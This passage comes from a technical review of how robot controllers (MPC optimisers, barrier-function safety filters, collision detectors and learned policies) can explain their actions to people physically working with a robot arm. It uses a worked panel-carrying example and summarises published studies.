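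This reading fails under a lasting force. Cao and Tang's controller estimates that force and cancels it. In simulation, a repeated 15 N push left an ordinary impedance controller 2.63 mm from its target and this one 0.033 mm away. The arm stayed closer because it pushed back using a stored estimate of the force, so dividing the force by the displacement would give a misleading stiffness of about 450,000 N/m. This design would be wrong for the panel, because the worker's push is supposed to move the load.

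### What a multiplier measures

When an MPC has several limits, an engineer needs to know which ones shaped the chosen action. The optimiser can help, because it usually calculates a multiplier for each limit. The panel gives a problem small enough to solve by hand. The controller wants a speed v close to 0.5 m/s, but a cap holds it to 0.25 m/s:

minimise (v − 0.5)² subject to v − 0.25 ≤ 0.

To solve it, add the constraint to the cost with a multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

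L = (v − 0.5)² + λ(v − 0.25).

At the best speed, the derivative of L with respect to v is zero, so 2(v − 0.5) + λ = 0. A second condition, λ(v − 0.25) = 0, means either the multiplier λ is zero or the speed is at the cap. If λ were zero, v would be 0.5 m/s, which exceeds the cap. So v is 0.25 m/s and λ is 0.5.

The multiplier measures how fast the cost falls as the speed cap rises. Raising the cap from 0.25 m/s to 0.26 m/s lowers the cost from 0.0625 to 0.0576. That drop of 0.0049 is close to the multiplier times the change in the cap, 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. This estimate is accurate only for small changes. Removing the cap lets the speed rise by 0.25 m/s and lowers the cost by 0.0625, half the estimate of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If the cap were 0.6 m/s, the panel would move at 0.5 m/s and the multiplier would be zero, so the cap would not explain the panel's speed.

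The size of a multiplier depends on how the engineer writes the problem. A multiplier of 0.5 in metres per second is 500 in millimetres per second. If the engineer makes the whole cost ten times as large, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 5, though the panel moves exactly as before. If the engineer instead writes the cap as a 10 N limit on the damping force, 40v, the constraint becomes 40v − 10 ≤ 0 and the multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0.0125. Software that picks the largest multiplier as the "main reason" could therefore choose a different one after a change of units.

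It is fairer to compare the savings from relaxing each limit by the same proportion. Relaxing the speed cap by 10%, or 0.025 m/s, would save about 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125. Relaxing the force limit by 10%, or 1 N, would save 0.0125 × 1 = 0.0125. The two savings now agree, as they should. But relaxing a force limit by 10% may be far more or less dangerous than relaxing a distance limit by 10%, so even this comparison involves a choice.

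Two limits that coincide cause a worse problem. Suppose the separation rule and a force limit both cap the panel at 0.25 m/s. If both are written as speed caps, their multipliers must add up to 0.5, but the optimiser can split that total in any way, even giving one limit 0.5 and the other zero. This is another case of overdetermination, so solving the problem again without one of the limits wouldn't show which was responsible either.

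### Turning multipliers into a written reason

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (HCA; Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) is the most developed attempt to explain MPC decisions in words. Abduction is reasoning from an outcome back to its most plausible cause. HCA uses three sources of evidence. The first is a map of physical influences, such as sunshine warming a greenhouse and ventilation cooling it. The second is the optimiser's multipliers. The third is a statistical search through past data for delayed effects, such as heating that tends to follow a drop in outdoor temperature by two hours.

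HCA tries five kinds of reason in a fixed order: an active safety limit, a lack of feasible alternatives, a predicted violation, a lower value of the cost function, and a match with past patterns. It takes the first one the evidence supports. To check whether a safety limit was the cause, it relaxes that limit and solves the control problem again. If the controller's first action changes and the new predicted motion breaks the original limit, HCA accepts the limit as the cause. A language model then writes up the result.

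In one example, a controller turned on a greenhouse's heating at 07:45, when the temperature inside was a comfortable 21.9°C. According to HCA's explanation, the temperature would have fallen to 17.5°C by 10:30 without heating, but would be 20.2°C with it. A reason based only on current temperatures would miss this. However, the explanation also wrongly called 18°C a hard safety limit, which an operator could believe. In the controller's settings, the hard limit was 14°C and 18°C was the edge of a comfort range.

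Naagarajan and colleagues tested HCA on simulated greenhouse control, data from a building's energy system and a standard chemical-process benchmark. Their main measure, answer correctness, scores each explanation from 0 to 1 on how closely its meaning and facts match a human-annotated reference. Calibration means choosing, for each system, how large a limit's multiplier must be before HCA treats that limit as active.

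| System | LIME | HCA, shared settings | HCA without past patterns | HCA after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.311 | 0.478 | 0.324 | not tested |
| Building | 0.225 | 0.394 | 0.216 | 0.894 |
| Chemical process | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.415 | 0.880 |

The improvement over LIME is clear in the greenhouse but small in the chemical process. The score of 0.478 comes from the greenhouse and the score of about 0.88 from the other two systems, although the researchers often present them as scores before and after calibration. The greenhouse controller treats its comfort limits as penalties in the cost function, so they have no multipliers to calibrate. The large gains elsewhere suggest that HCA's score depends mostly on identifying the right limit, and they show how much the scale of the multipliers matters. Applying the building's thresholds to the chemical process lowered the score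 by about 20%.

In the greenhouse, removing any one of the three sources of evidence lowered the score by 32–37%. In the chemical process, removing the past patterns raised it from 0.406 to 0.415, and removing either of the other sources lowered it by less than 4%. Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that all three sources are essential, but for the chemical process, HCA could probably do without the months of data that the statistical search needs.

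Seven experts, four of them control engineers, also rated the explanations. On average, the explanations scored 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. The experts agreed poorly about accuracy, so the averages are only a rough guide. In direct comparisons, they preferred HCA to LIME 68% of the time for identifying the root cause and 65% of the time for explaining the action's timing.

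HCA's most serious weakness is that it sometimes described actions taken because of a forecast, which it was meant to explain, as reactions to current conditions. The error rate reached 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building. The researchers blame the statistical search, which favours changes that have already happened over predicted ones.

### Large plants and learned stand-ins

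HCA searches for the limit behind an action. In a refinery, an engineer may also want to know which valve or flow the controller is using to stay within that limit. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) addresses this question for controllers that set their long-term targets by linear programming, where the objective and the limits are linear. Engineers in this field call multipliers shadow prices.

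Siang and O'Connor split each shadow price into contributions from the inputs that are still free to move. In their small example, a shadow price of about −56 is the sum of −81 from one input and +25 from another. The first contribution is a gain from relaxing the limit, and the second offsets part of that gain. The method then pairs each active limit with one input, so an engineer can see, for example, that the controller is using steam flow to hold a product at its purity limit.

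The researchers applied the method to 200 days of minute-by-minute data from an industrial controller with 30 inputs and 63 outputs. One input was paired with the upper limit of the same output 99.4% of the time. Another was stuck at its own lower limit 55% of the time, a pattern an engineer would want to investigate. Operators may switch off such a controller if they can't make sense of it.

Shadow prices, like other multipliers, depend on the choice of units, so the method rescales them before comparing inputs. Siang and O'Connor chose the scaling that produced the pairings that engineers found most sensible, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed correct answer to check against. On a robot arm, a similar split might show which joint did most to keep a force within its limit. The method would need changes first, because it assumes a linear cost and an arm's controller usually has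 a quadratic one.

In *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, Lee and Mitrai (2026) explained an optimiser's solutions indirectly, by first training a neural network to predict them for a simulated chemical reactor. The network used a graph that connects each variable with the constraints it appears in. A second program then searched for the smallest part of the graph that still gave nearly the same prediction. In their example, the network's flow rates were off by 2.4% on average, and each explanation took about 2 seconds.

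For the first flow rate, this explanation ranked an inactive limit on increasing the flow above an active limit on decreasing it. It agreed only partly with the optimiser's output, which showed which limits were active. Lee and Mitrai say clearly that they explain the network's prediction, not the optimiser's decision. When the optimiser is available, reading its active limits is quicker and more reliable. The graph method makes more sense when a network has replaced the optimiser to save time.

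### What would change on an arm

HCA, the shadow-price method and the graph method have been tried only on greenhouses, buildings and process plants. No published trial appears to have tested explanations of this kind on a robot arm in contact with a person. In one of the nearest studies, *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot's arm touched 11 people as they sat or lay down, and 10 preferred describing in words how the contact should change to rating its strength. The study didn't test whether the robot could explain its own actions to them. In another, *Tune to Learn* (2026), 12 people rated how intuitive different controller settings felt over 1,297 trials, but they steered the arm with a handheld device and received no explanations.

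Speed is the most obvious difference. The greenhouse controller made a decision every 15 minutes, while Cao and Tang's MPC makes one every 10 milliseconds. Naagarajan and colleagues report 0.7–1.4 seconds per explanation in one place and an average of 8.3 seconds in another, most of it spent waiting for the language model. In 8.3 seconds, the panel moves about 2 m at its reduced speed. Writing the sentences for each limit in advance would remove most of that delay. Solving the control problem a second time is less of an obstacle, since the controller must already solve it within 10 milliseconds and a second processor could do the extra work.

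An explanation could also flicker. When a multiplier was close to the threshold, HCA switched between safety and cost as the reason, which affected 3.8% of time steps. On the arm, at 100 Hz, the same rate would affect nearly four decisions a second. The display should ignore very brief changes, for example by keeping a message on until its limit has been inactive for 0.2 seconds, but the arm itself must still respond at once.

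HCA can reuse the same weather forecast when it solves the problem again, because heating a greenhouse doesn't change the weather. But a worker might push less hard as the panel speeds up, easing off from 20 N to 15 N. The explanation should therefore be "With the same push, the panel would move at 0.5 m/s without the cap", which doesn't require predicting what the worker would do.

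## Explaining a safety stop or an overridden command

The cap that holds the panel at half speed comes from a safety filter, which checks each command and changes any that would break a safety condition. Filters are among the easier parts of a robot to explain, because if the command sent to the motors differs from the controller's command, the filter changed it. It is harder to say why the filter acted at that moment and whether its information about the scene was accurate.

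### How a barrier filter slows the panel

Many filters use a control barrier function, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proposed as a tool for designing controllers that keep a system safe. The function h measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a compact form of the filter. For a single speed command u, the filter's problem is to

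minimise (u − u_nom)² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh,

where u_nom is the controller's command, ḣ the rate at which the margin changes and α a positive gain. The margin can shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at h = 0 it can't shrink at all. A robot that starts inside the boundary stays inside, as long as the model of the scene is accurate and the arm does what the filter commands.

For the panel, let d be the distance between the arm and the bystander, with margin h = d − 0.5 m and α = 1 per second. If the arm heads straight for a stationary bystander, the margin shrinks at the arm's speed, so the filter caps that speed at αh. With the bystander at 0.75 m, h is 0.25 m, so the filter replaces the controller's command of 0.5 m/s with 0.25 m/s, the closest speed it permits. At 1.0 m, the cap is 0.5 m/s and the filter leaves the command unchanged. For speeds up to 1 m/s, this filter requires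 slightly more distance than the separation rule, which allowed 0.25 m/s at 0.70 m.

If the bystander stays still and the panel keeps approaching, the speed cap falls as the gap narrows. One second later, the panel has moved 16 cm and can go no faster than 0.09 m/s. The worker would feel the panel getting steadily heavier, so any distance or speed in a message has to keep updating.

The cap depends on the gain as well as the distance. With α = 2, the cap at 0.75 m would be 0.5 m/s and the bystander wouldn't slow the panel. With α = 0.5, the cap would be 0.125 m/s and the slowdown would begin at 1.5 m. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the gain as a setting that can make the filter anything from a permissive check to a supervisor that intervenes early. A full explanation of the slowdown therefore includes both the bystander and the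 gain the designer chose, and a developer who thinks the arm is too cautious needs to know that gain.

A filter can also change the panel's direction. Suppose the worker pushes it at 0.5 m/s along a line 30° to one side of the bystander. Its speed towards the bystander is then 0.43 m/s and its sideways speed is 0.25 m/s. The filter reduces only the speed towards the bystander, to 0.25 m/s. The panel therefore slows to 0.35 m/s and veers to 45° from the bystander, and a message that it has "slowed" doesn't explain the change of direction.

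All these figures assume a stationary bystander. If the bystander walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the margin shrinks at that rate even when the arm is still. A filter that accounted for this would need the arm to retreat at 1.35 m/s from a gap of 0.75 m, which would shove the panel into the worker. Some filters ignore the obstacle's velocity, including the one in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026). Such a filter's guarantee of staying inside the boundary doesn't cover somebody who walks into the gap, and an explanation shouldn't suggest that it does.

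### Answering why, why not and what if

The worker's likely questions need only simple arithmetic:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the panel moving at 0.25 m/s? | 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 | A person 0.75 m away caps the speed at 0.25 m/s. |
| Why not 0.5 m/s? | 0.5 is twice 0.25 | The panel would use up the margin twice as fast as the filter permits. |
| What if I push with 30 N? | 30/40 = 0.75, still above the cap | The panel won't go any faster. |
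| What if the bystander steps back 10 cm? | 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 | The panel could move at 0.35 m/s. |
| What if the bystander steps back 25 cm? | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | The panel could move at its full 0.5 m/s. |

Xu and colleagues' dialogue framework lets a robot answer "why", "why not" and "what if" questions. At each step, the robot records a state, the action it took and the set of active constraints. The state covers the person, the robot, the surroundings and the safety parameters, such as the minimum distance. To explain why it stopped, the robot looks up the constraint that triggered the stop. For "why not", it finds the safety parameter that the alternative action would violate. For "what if", it changes the recorded state as the person suggests and checks the constraints again. The safety parameters stay fixed, so a person cannot lower the limits through dialogue.

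Their example is a mobile robot carrying steel beams across a building site. A forklift blocks its view, and its visibility confidence falls to 0.52, below the required 0.60. The robot slows down and, when asked, explains that its sensing confidence has dropped below the safe threshold. In a longer version of the dialogue, the worker asks whether the forklift was responsible, and the robot confirms it. This is far more useful to the worker than a confidence score because somebody can move the forklift.

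The example leaves two points unresolved. In the text, the robot slows down at 0.52, but under the paper's list of rules it would pause. When the worker offers to guide it past the forklift, the robot agrees on condition that the worker stays within one metre. Elsewhere the paper gives 1.5 m as an example of a distance at which the robot stops. If that limit applied here, the robot would be asking the worker to stay inside its stop zone. Manual guidance may have a separate limit, but then the robot should explain that the limit has changed.

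The prototype is a small set of hand-written rules, which Xu and colleagues demonstrated on a simulated sequence of events, without a user study. They claim that explanations add little computation, which is plausible because most explanations are look-ups, but they give no timings. The design still suits the panel because the answers come from the same record that determined the action.

### Filter states in an operator's headset

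When a person steers a robot directly, the filter overrides the person's commands instead of a controller's. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter for AI-assisted motor racing that changes the driver's actions as little as possible. Small corrections are more comfortable than abrupt ones but easier to miss, and a driver who misses them may misjudge how the car handles.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, showed operators what the filter was doing. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid to work one of two wall-mounted switches, neither of them live. The filter kept the robot's tool 5 cm away from the other switch and the walls. The headset showed the robot's camera image, the chosen switch, the nearest forbidden object and its estimated distance, and the time since the filter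 last corrected a command. It also showed which of six states the system was in: paused, following unchanged, environment-filtered, native-limited (held to the joints' own limits), returning or waiting.

The operator made 12 attempts, six from each of two standing positions, and worked the chosen switch in 10 of them. The tool never touched the forbidden switch. The filter changed the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles at the first position and 26.78% at the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that the second figure is higher because the tool started closer to the forbidden switch, 12.3 cm away instead of 28.5 cm. The operator ended every attempt by deliberately steering towards the forbidden switch until the filter stopped the tool, so neither figure shows how often the filter would act in normal work.

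The state "following unchanged" may be the most useful of the six, because it rules out the filter as the cause of a problem. In both failed attempts, the operator had changed to the other switch and afterwards blamed the arm's reach. In one of them, the filter wasn't altering the command when the tool came closest to the switch, so adjusting the filter would not have helped.

"Waiting" is less informative because it doesn't tell the operator whether a hold will clear in an instant or never clear without help. The arm held still 158 times because it had no acceptable command, and 148 of these holds lasted at most two control cycles, or about 0.04 seconds. The longest lasted 61.38 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box that represented the forbidden switch, and the software could no longer calculate a valid direction between them. Since the arm didn't move, the calculation kept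 failing until the operator requested a manual return. Another hold lasted 8.74 seconds because an exact check rejected every step that the filter's simplified constraints allowed.

The display also has to make clear whether a distance is commanded or measured. The commanded position stayed at least 50.00 mm from the forbidden switch, but the arm lagged behind its commands and came within 49.04 mm. In two cases the arm retreated when its measured distance reached the 50 mm limit, while the commanded distance was still about 61 mm. If the display had shown only the commanded distance, those retreats would have looked like mistakes.

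Liu and colleagues showed that a robot can report its filter's state live, but they didn't compare operators with and without the display, so their study doesn't show whether this helps anyone. Guler and colleagues compared six combinations of assistance and obstacle avoidance in virtual reality with 10 people, but didn't test explanations either. Participants tended to prefer either no assistance or assistance with the barrier filter, though the combined scores for workload, control, help and safety didn't differ significantly.

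### Stops after contact

Distance filters act before anyone touches the arm. A collision stop acts afterwards, and many arms detect the collision without a touch sensor. *TATIC* (2026), a system that infers what people mean when they push a robot, uses the common method:

τ_ext = τ_measured − τ_model.

Here τ_model is the torque that the arm's equations of motion predict from its pose, speed and acceleration, and τ_ext is the torque they don't account for. The software combines τ_ext from all the joints into one number and smooths it. It registers a contact when that number stays above a threshold for several samples in a row.

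Calculating acceleration from position readings adds noise and delay. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) therefore recommends tracking the arm's momentum and treating any change that the motors, gravity and friction don't explain as the effect of an outside force. This also helps locate the contact, because each joint's momentum responds only to the torques at that joint.

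Suppose the model predicts 30 N·m at one joint, the sensor measures 38 N·m and the threshold is 5 N·m. The 8 N·m difference exceeds the threshold, so the arm stops. A person's shoulder pressing with 20 N at a point 0.4 m from the joint would produce this difference, but a panel 2 kg heavier than the software expects, held 0.4 m out, would produce almost the same one. At this stage the robot has enough evidence to report an unexpected load, but not enough to report a collision.

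Haddadin and colleagues describe later phases that find where the contact is, how strong it is and whether it was an accident. Each one supports a more specific message:

| Result | Message it supports |
|---|---|
| Measured and expected torque differ | "Stopped: unexpected load on joint 2" |
| Contact location | "Stopped: contact on the upper arm" |
| Size and direction of the force | "Stopped: pushed from the left with about 30 N" |
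| Accident or intended touch | "Stopped: treated as a collision. Select guiding mode to move the arm by hand." |

The pattern of readings across a robot's joints often shows where contact occurred, because joints beyond that point don't carry the load. In *Research on Robot Collision Response Based on Human–Robot Collaboration*, volunteers pushed the upper arm of a six-joint robot, and only joints 1 and 2 registered the push.

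Haddadin and colleagues warn that a stopped robot may block or constrain the person it has touched. Someone trapped between the panel and the frame needs to know how to release the arm before they need to know why it stopped.

### Telling an intended push from an accident

Force alone doesn't show whether a contact was intended, because a firm push and a light collision can be equally strong. In *Raising the threshold for protective stop*, a thread on the user forum of the robot maker Universal Robots, someone describes an arm that simulates an aircraft door lever and makes a protective stop if a person pulls the handle too hard. According to a reply, the safety system compares the estimated motor current with the actual current, and users can raise the limit but not switch the check off. "Pulled too hard" would explain this stop better than "Collision detected", because the person meant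 to pull and would learn what to change.

Human Robot Collaboration LAB's *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies the type of contact from joint position, speed and torque over windows of about 200 milliseconds. The panel moves 5 cm in that time at its reduced speed, so the arm should stop at once and give the type of contact in a second message.

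Another approach is to make the robot's response to contact depend on its mode. *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching and correcting robot skills by touch, speech and a screen, disables the collision stop while detecting intentional touch. A 20 N push can then change the robot's path, while the same push in another mode might stop the arm, so any explanation has to name the mode. MOMO also ignores estimated forces below 7 N, so someone who pushes with 5 N and gets no response needs to be told about that limit. The weakness of this approach is that the robot can mistake an accidental bump for an instruction. It might then report that it changed its path at the person's request when the person had only stumbled.

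Carrying a panel makes collisions harder to detect because the worker's push travels through the panel into the joints. Okabe and Honda (2026), in *Sensorless Collision-Detection Method Exploiting Static Redundancy for Robustness to Manipulation Forces*, describe a detector designed to handle unknown forces from the task using only joint position or motor current sensors. The right response may also depend on whether the arm hit a person or an object. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) warns that many parts of the human body are hard enough to pass for objects. A robot that reports "contact with object" may have hit an elbow, so the message should leave out the word "object" when the classifier is unsure.

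### Collision detectors that people can inspect

Researchers have also tried to make collision detectors readable. In *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*, Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026) labelled 300,000 simulated poses of a six-joint arm as colliding or free. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on half of the poses, then reduced the forest to 23 rules. One rule predicts a collision if joint 2 is below −90° and joint 3 is above 45°. A safety engineer can check, without running a simulator, that the upper arm would hit the obstacle behind it in those poses.

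The rules take about 4 microseconds per pose, but at the settings that catch most collisions their precision is only about 0.67, so roughly one in three of the poses they flag is collision-free. If such a rule stopped the arm, the message could quote the rule correctly and still be wrong about the danger. The rules also miss some collisions where clearances are thin, and Jafarian and colleagues recommend a full physics check before the arm moves. The rules cover only a fixed workspace with no people walking through it. They predict collisions from joint angles, so they can't explain a stop caused by a push.

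*Neural Minimum-Distance Estimation for Collision-Aware Operation of Multi-Arm Laparoscopy Surgical Robots* (2026) measures which inputs matter to a neural network that estimates the distance between two surgical arms from their 14 joint angles. The researchers shuffled the readings of one joint at a time and measured how much worse the estimates became. The base and first shoulder joints mattered most by far, and the wrist joints hardly at all, so the researchers retrained the network on eight joints with almost no loss of accuracy. These results help a developer choose sensors, but a surgeon who wants to know why the arms are too close at a given moment would learn more from the estimated distance and a picture of the two nearest parts.

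### How stop explanations go wrong

The most common mistake is to name the threshold without explaining why it was crossed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, illustrate the general problem with a robot that fails to grasp a cup. The logged failure "records an outcome, not its cause", which could be an outdated position estimate, a bad grasp or late execution.

Robot makers' support pages describe similar cases. *Arm stops abruptly at "fast" velocity*, about a Hello Robot machine, explains that fast motion or a heavy load can trigger a contact stop when nothing has touched the arm. *Practical guide to guarded contacts* adds that internal friction tends to grow over the robot's life and can also cause false contacts. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Starting up collision detection* gives another possible cause, a control program that overruns its time slot. The message "Torque limit exceeded"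 would be true in all of these cases, but users couldn't tell from it whether to look for a person, lighten the load, service a joint or fix the software.

The evidence for a stop can also disappear. In an experiment in *Servo Collision Detection Control System Based on Robot Dynamics*, both the calculated and the measured torque were zero after the emergency stop. Software that explains the stop therefore has to save the readings from just before it, because the later values show no discrepancy.

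A wrong distance reading is harder to spot. Suppose the scanner places the bystander at 0.75 m when they are really 1.0 m away. The message "person 0.75 m away" correctly reports why the filter acted, but the distance is wrong. Advising the bystander to stand 1.0 m away would not help, because they are already there, but advising them to step back 25 cm would, because the scanner would then read 1.0 m. Stop explanations can reveal an overcautious sensor like this one, but they rarely reveal a dangerous one, because if the scanner overestimated the distance, the arm would move too fast and there would be no stop to explain.

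Several constraints can also act together. The filter on the humanoid had 76 constraints, but the display showed only the nearest object, which may not be the one limiting the motion. A wall 6 cm to the side may limit it less than a switch 8 cm ahead. In the panel example, suppose two people stand in front of the arm at 0.75 m and 0.80 m. If the nearer one steps back to 1.0 m, the panel speeds up only to 0.30 m/s, because the other person's distance now limits its speed. To answer a "what if" question, the system has to check every constraint again, not just the one removed.

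Some filters make this harder by merging their constraints. Guler and colleagues combine the constraints into one value, (1/T) log Σ exp(T cᵢ), which is a smooth approximation of the largest cᵢ. Each cᵢ is positive if constraint i is broken, and a larger T makes the approximation closer. With T = 10 and two constraints that each have 0.05 to spare (c₁ = c₂ = −0.05), the formula gives about +0.02. The filter would act even though neither constraint alone required it, so the action couldn't be explained by naming a single constraint.

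A barrier filter's explanations can flicker near a threshold, as HCA's did. If the bystander stands about 1.0 m away and the distance reading varies by 2 cm either way, the cap moves between 0.48 and 0.52 m/s. The filter then switches on and off, though the panel's speed changes by no more than 0.02 m/s. A display could show no explanation until the filter cuts the speed by at least 10%, which here happens when the bystander is within 0.95 m. Switching between controllers is more noticeable. The cobot in *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) switches to a learned avoidance policy when a learned danger score exceeds 0.8 and switches back when it falls. A worker would learn almost nothing from "Danger score 0.81". The score is the larger of two values, one for the robot's body and one for its tool, so the robot could at least report which was at risk.

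A filter can also stop a robot before it reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted stopping points and endless loops. If the frame is directly behind the bystander, the panel will slow to a stop about 0.5 m from the bystander. "Person ahead" is a correct explanation, but the worker also needs to know that the panel will stay there unless the person moves or the planner finds another route.

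Safe advice from the robot can quickly become unsafe. A worker who hears that the panel will return to full speed once the bystander steps back may push harder while waiting. At 40 N, the controller commands 1 m/s, but the filter still holds the panel at 0.25 m/s. If the bystander then walks away at 1.6 m/s, the cap rises and the panel can reach almost 1 m/s in about a second. Xu and colleagues' robot, which lets a worker guide it if they stay within a metre, has a similar problem if the forklift starts moving again. The robot should withdraw any advice as soon as the readings behind it change, and its message should include guidance on how hard to push, such as "Slowed: person 0.75 m away. Don't push harder."

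## Explaining motion produced by a learned policy

A safety filter's log can show that the filter changed a command, but not why the program issued the original command. If the program is an admittance law, an engineer can work out the reason from its mass and damping. A learned policy may have billions of parameters, and none of them is labeled as a physical quantity like mass or damping.

### How learned policies reach people

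Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The most cautious way to use it in physical interaction is to keep the admittance law and let the policy adjust the damping or virtual mass. In *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, Yu (2026) rates this approach as the closest to industrial use because it runs on ordinary force-controlled arms and needs only minutes of contact data from one user.

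Other policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which takes few resources and needs no reward, but small errors matter far more once the arm touches something. If an imitating policy commands a position 2 mm too far into a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the arm pushes 20 N too hard. The same 2 mm error would be unnoticeable in free air. Yu warns that such policies therefore fail abruptly at contact.

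Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motion directly. Yu sees them as an emerging direction for robots that work with people, but doubts that knowledge of contact will generalise across tasks as easily as visual knowledge does.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that learned methods for tasks with sustained contact mostly output positions, forces or stiffness settings, which a conventional controller turns into torques. An engineer can then explain how a command became a force, but still has to find out why the policy chose that command.

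### Scoring inputs and rewards

As in perception, attribution methods are easiest to use on a policy with a camera. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) covered one cell of a grid over the workspace of ACT, a small imitation policy that takes no instructions. ACT's success rate fell from 100% to 10% on passing a cube between two arms and from 78% to 20% on an insertion task. The result shows that the policy needs that part of the image, but doesn't show what the policy uses it for.

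In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each whole input mattered to a driving model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a direction. They removed one input at a time and recorded how far the log probability of the correct direction fell. It fell by 0.25 on average when they blacked out the image and by 1.81 when they blanked the reasoning, which means the probability itself typically fell by factors of about 1.3 and 6. A developer would want to know that the model's choice of direction depended so heavily on its own text.

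If engineers trained the policy with rewards, they can also explain a choice by its expected benefits. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the predicted future reward Q of taking action a in state s into named parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose a policy chooses the panel's damping, and its designer rewards progress and penalises the worker's effort and shaking:

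| Predicted reward | Damping of 40 N·s/m | Damping of 80 N·s/m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Worker's effort | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Shaking | −6 | −1 | +5 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | +1 |

The policy chooses 80 N·s/m. Less shaking is enough to explain the choice, since its gain of 5 outweighs the combined loss of 4. The worker could read "Moving slowly to stop the panel shaking", which is more useful than a list of attribution scores. But the gain and losses are the network's predictions, so the panel might not have shaken at all. The method also doesn't work for a policy that only imitates demonstrations, which has no reward to split.

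### Copying the policy into a readable form

Another approach is to record what the policy does in many situations and fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the record. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this for a version of the video game Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart, and could then prove properties of the trees. Both problems have only a few inputs, each with a clear meaning.

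An arm in contact is a much harder case. If the policy makes 1,000 decisions a second, a tree that matches 95% of them differs from the policy about 50 times a second on average. Those mismatches may also cluster. Suppose a carry lasts 10 seconds and the panel touches the frame only in the last half second. The tree could match the policy for the first 9.5 seconds, get all 500 decisions during contact wrong, and still score 95%.

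This is likely to happen during contact. Few of the training examples involve contact, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the equations of motion switch abruptly as an arm goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding. Engineers should therefore measure agreement during contact separately, both by counting matching decisions and by measuring differences in force in newtons. For continuous commands, they also have to decide how close two commands must be to count as a match. Bastani and colleagues' method should help, because it gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

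A disagreement between the tree and the policy produces a wrong explanation if the tree only explains the policy, but if the tree replaces the policy, the disagreement also changes how the arm moves and can lead to further errors.

Copying a policy into a tree is safer when the policy makes decisions less often. If a policy picks a waypoint twice a second, a tree that matches it 95% of the time would pick a different one about once every 10 seconds. A behaviour tree suits even less frequent choices, such as when to grip, lift or let go, but it wouldn't explain how hard the arm pushes.

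A summary of a policy in words is also a kind of copy. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) had programmers label a robot's actions and the conditions it could detect. Their software recorded which conditions accompanied each action, then looked for a short combination of conditions that answered questions such as "When do you do this?". For the panel, the answer might be "I slow down when a person is near and the panel is raised". A current language model could phrase this more naturally, but the answer would be no more accurate than the record it was based on.

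### Reading and steering internal features

Researchers can also look inside the network for the reason for a motion. Each layer of a VLA produces a long list of numbers, called activations. "Reading" a feature means predicting something meaningful, such as the hand's height, from the activations. "Steering" means changing the activations and seeing whether the robot's motion changes as expected.

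*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* identifies neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "low". In tests with a real arm carrying toys, strengthening the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and strengthening the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements per command. Strengthening the "high" and "fast" neurons had hardly any effect. The arm executed only the unsteered commands in the speed test, so the test measured the effect on the model's commands, not on the arm's motion. According to the paper, such groups of neurons can also mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck".

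In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors on the activations of four VLAs. The predictors recovered the position of the robot's hand well (R² of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect) but the commanded motion much less well. The researchers then steered the models by making the smallest change to the activations that would bring a prediction into a chosen range. When a robot had to pick up a mug of coffee, it grasped the handle in 14% of 50 attempts without steering, 46% with a better-worded instruction and 74% with steering.

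Steering added only about 1% to computing time, but Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee safety. When they tried to keep a simulated robot from lifting objects too high or too low, clipping its commands worked well, so engineers have little reason to enforce a limit through the network's activations if they can write it as a number.

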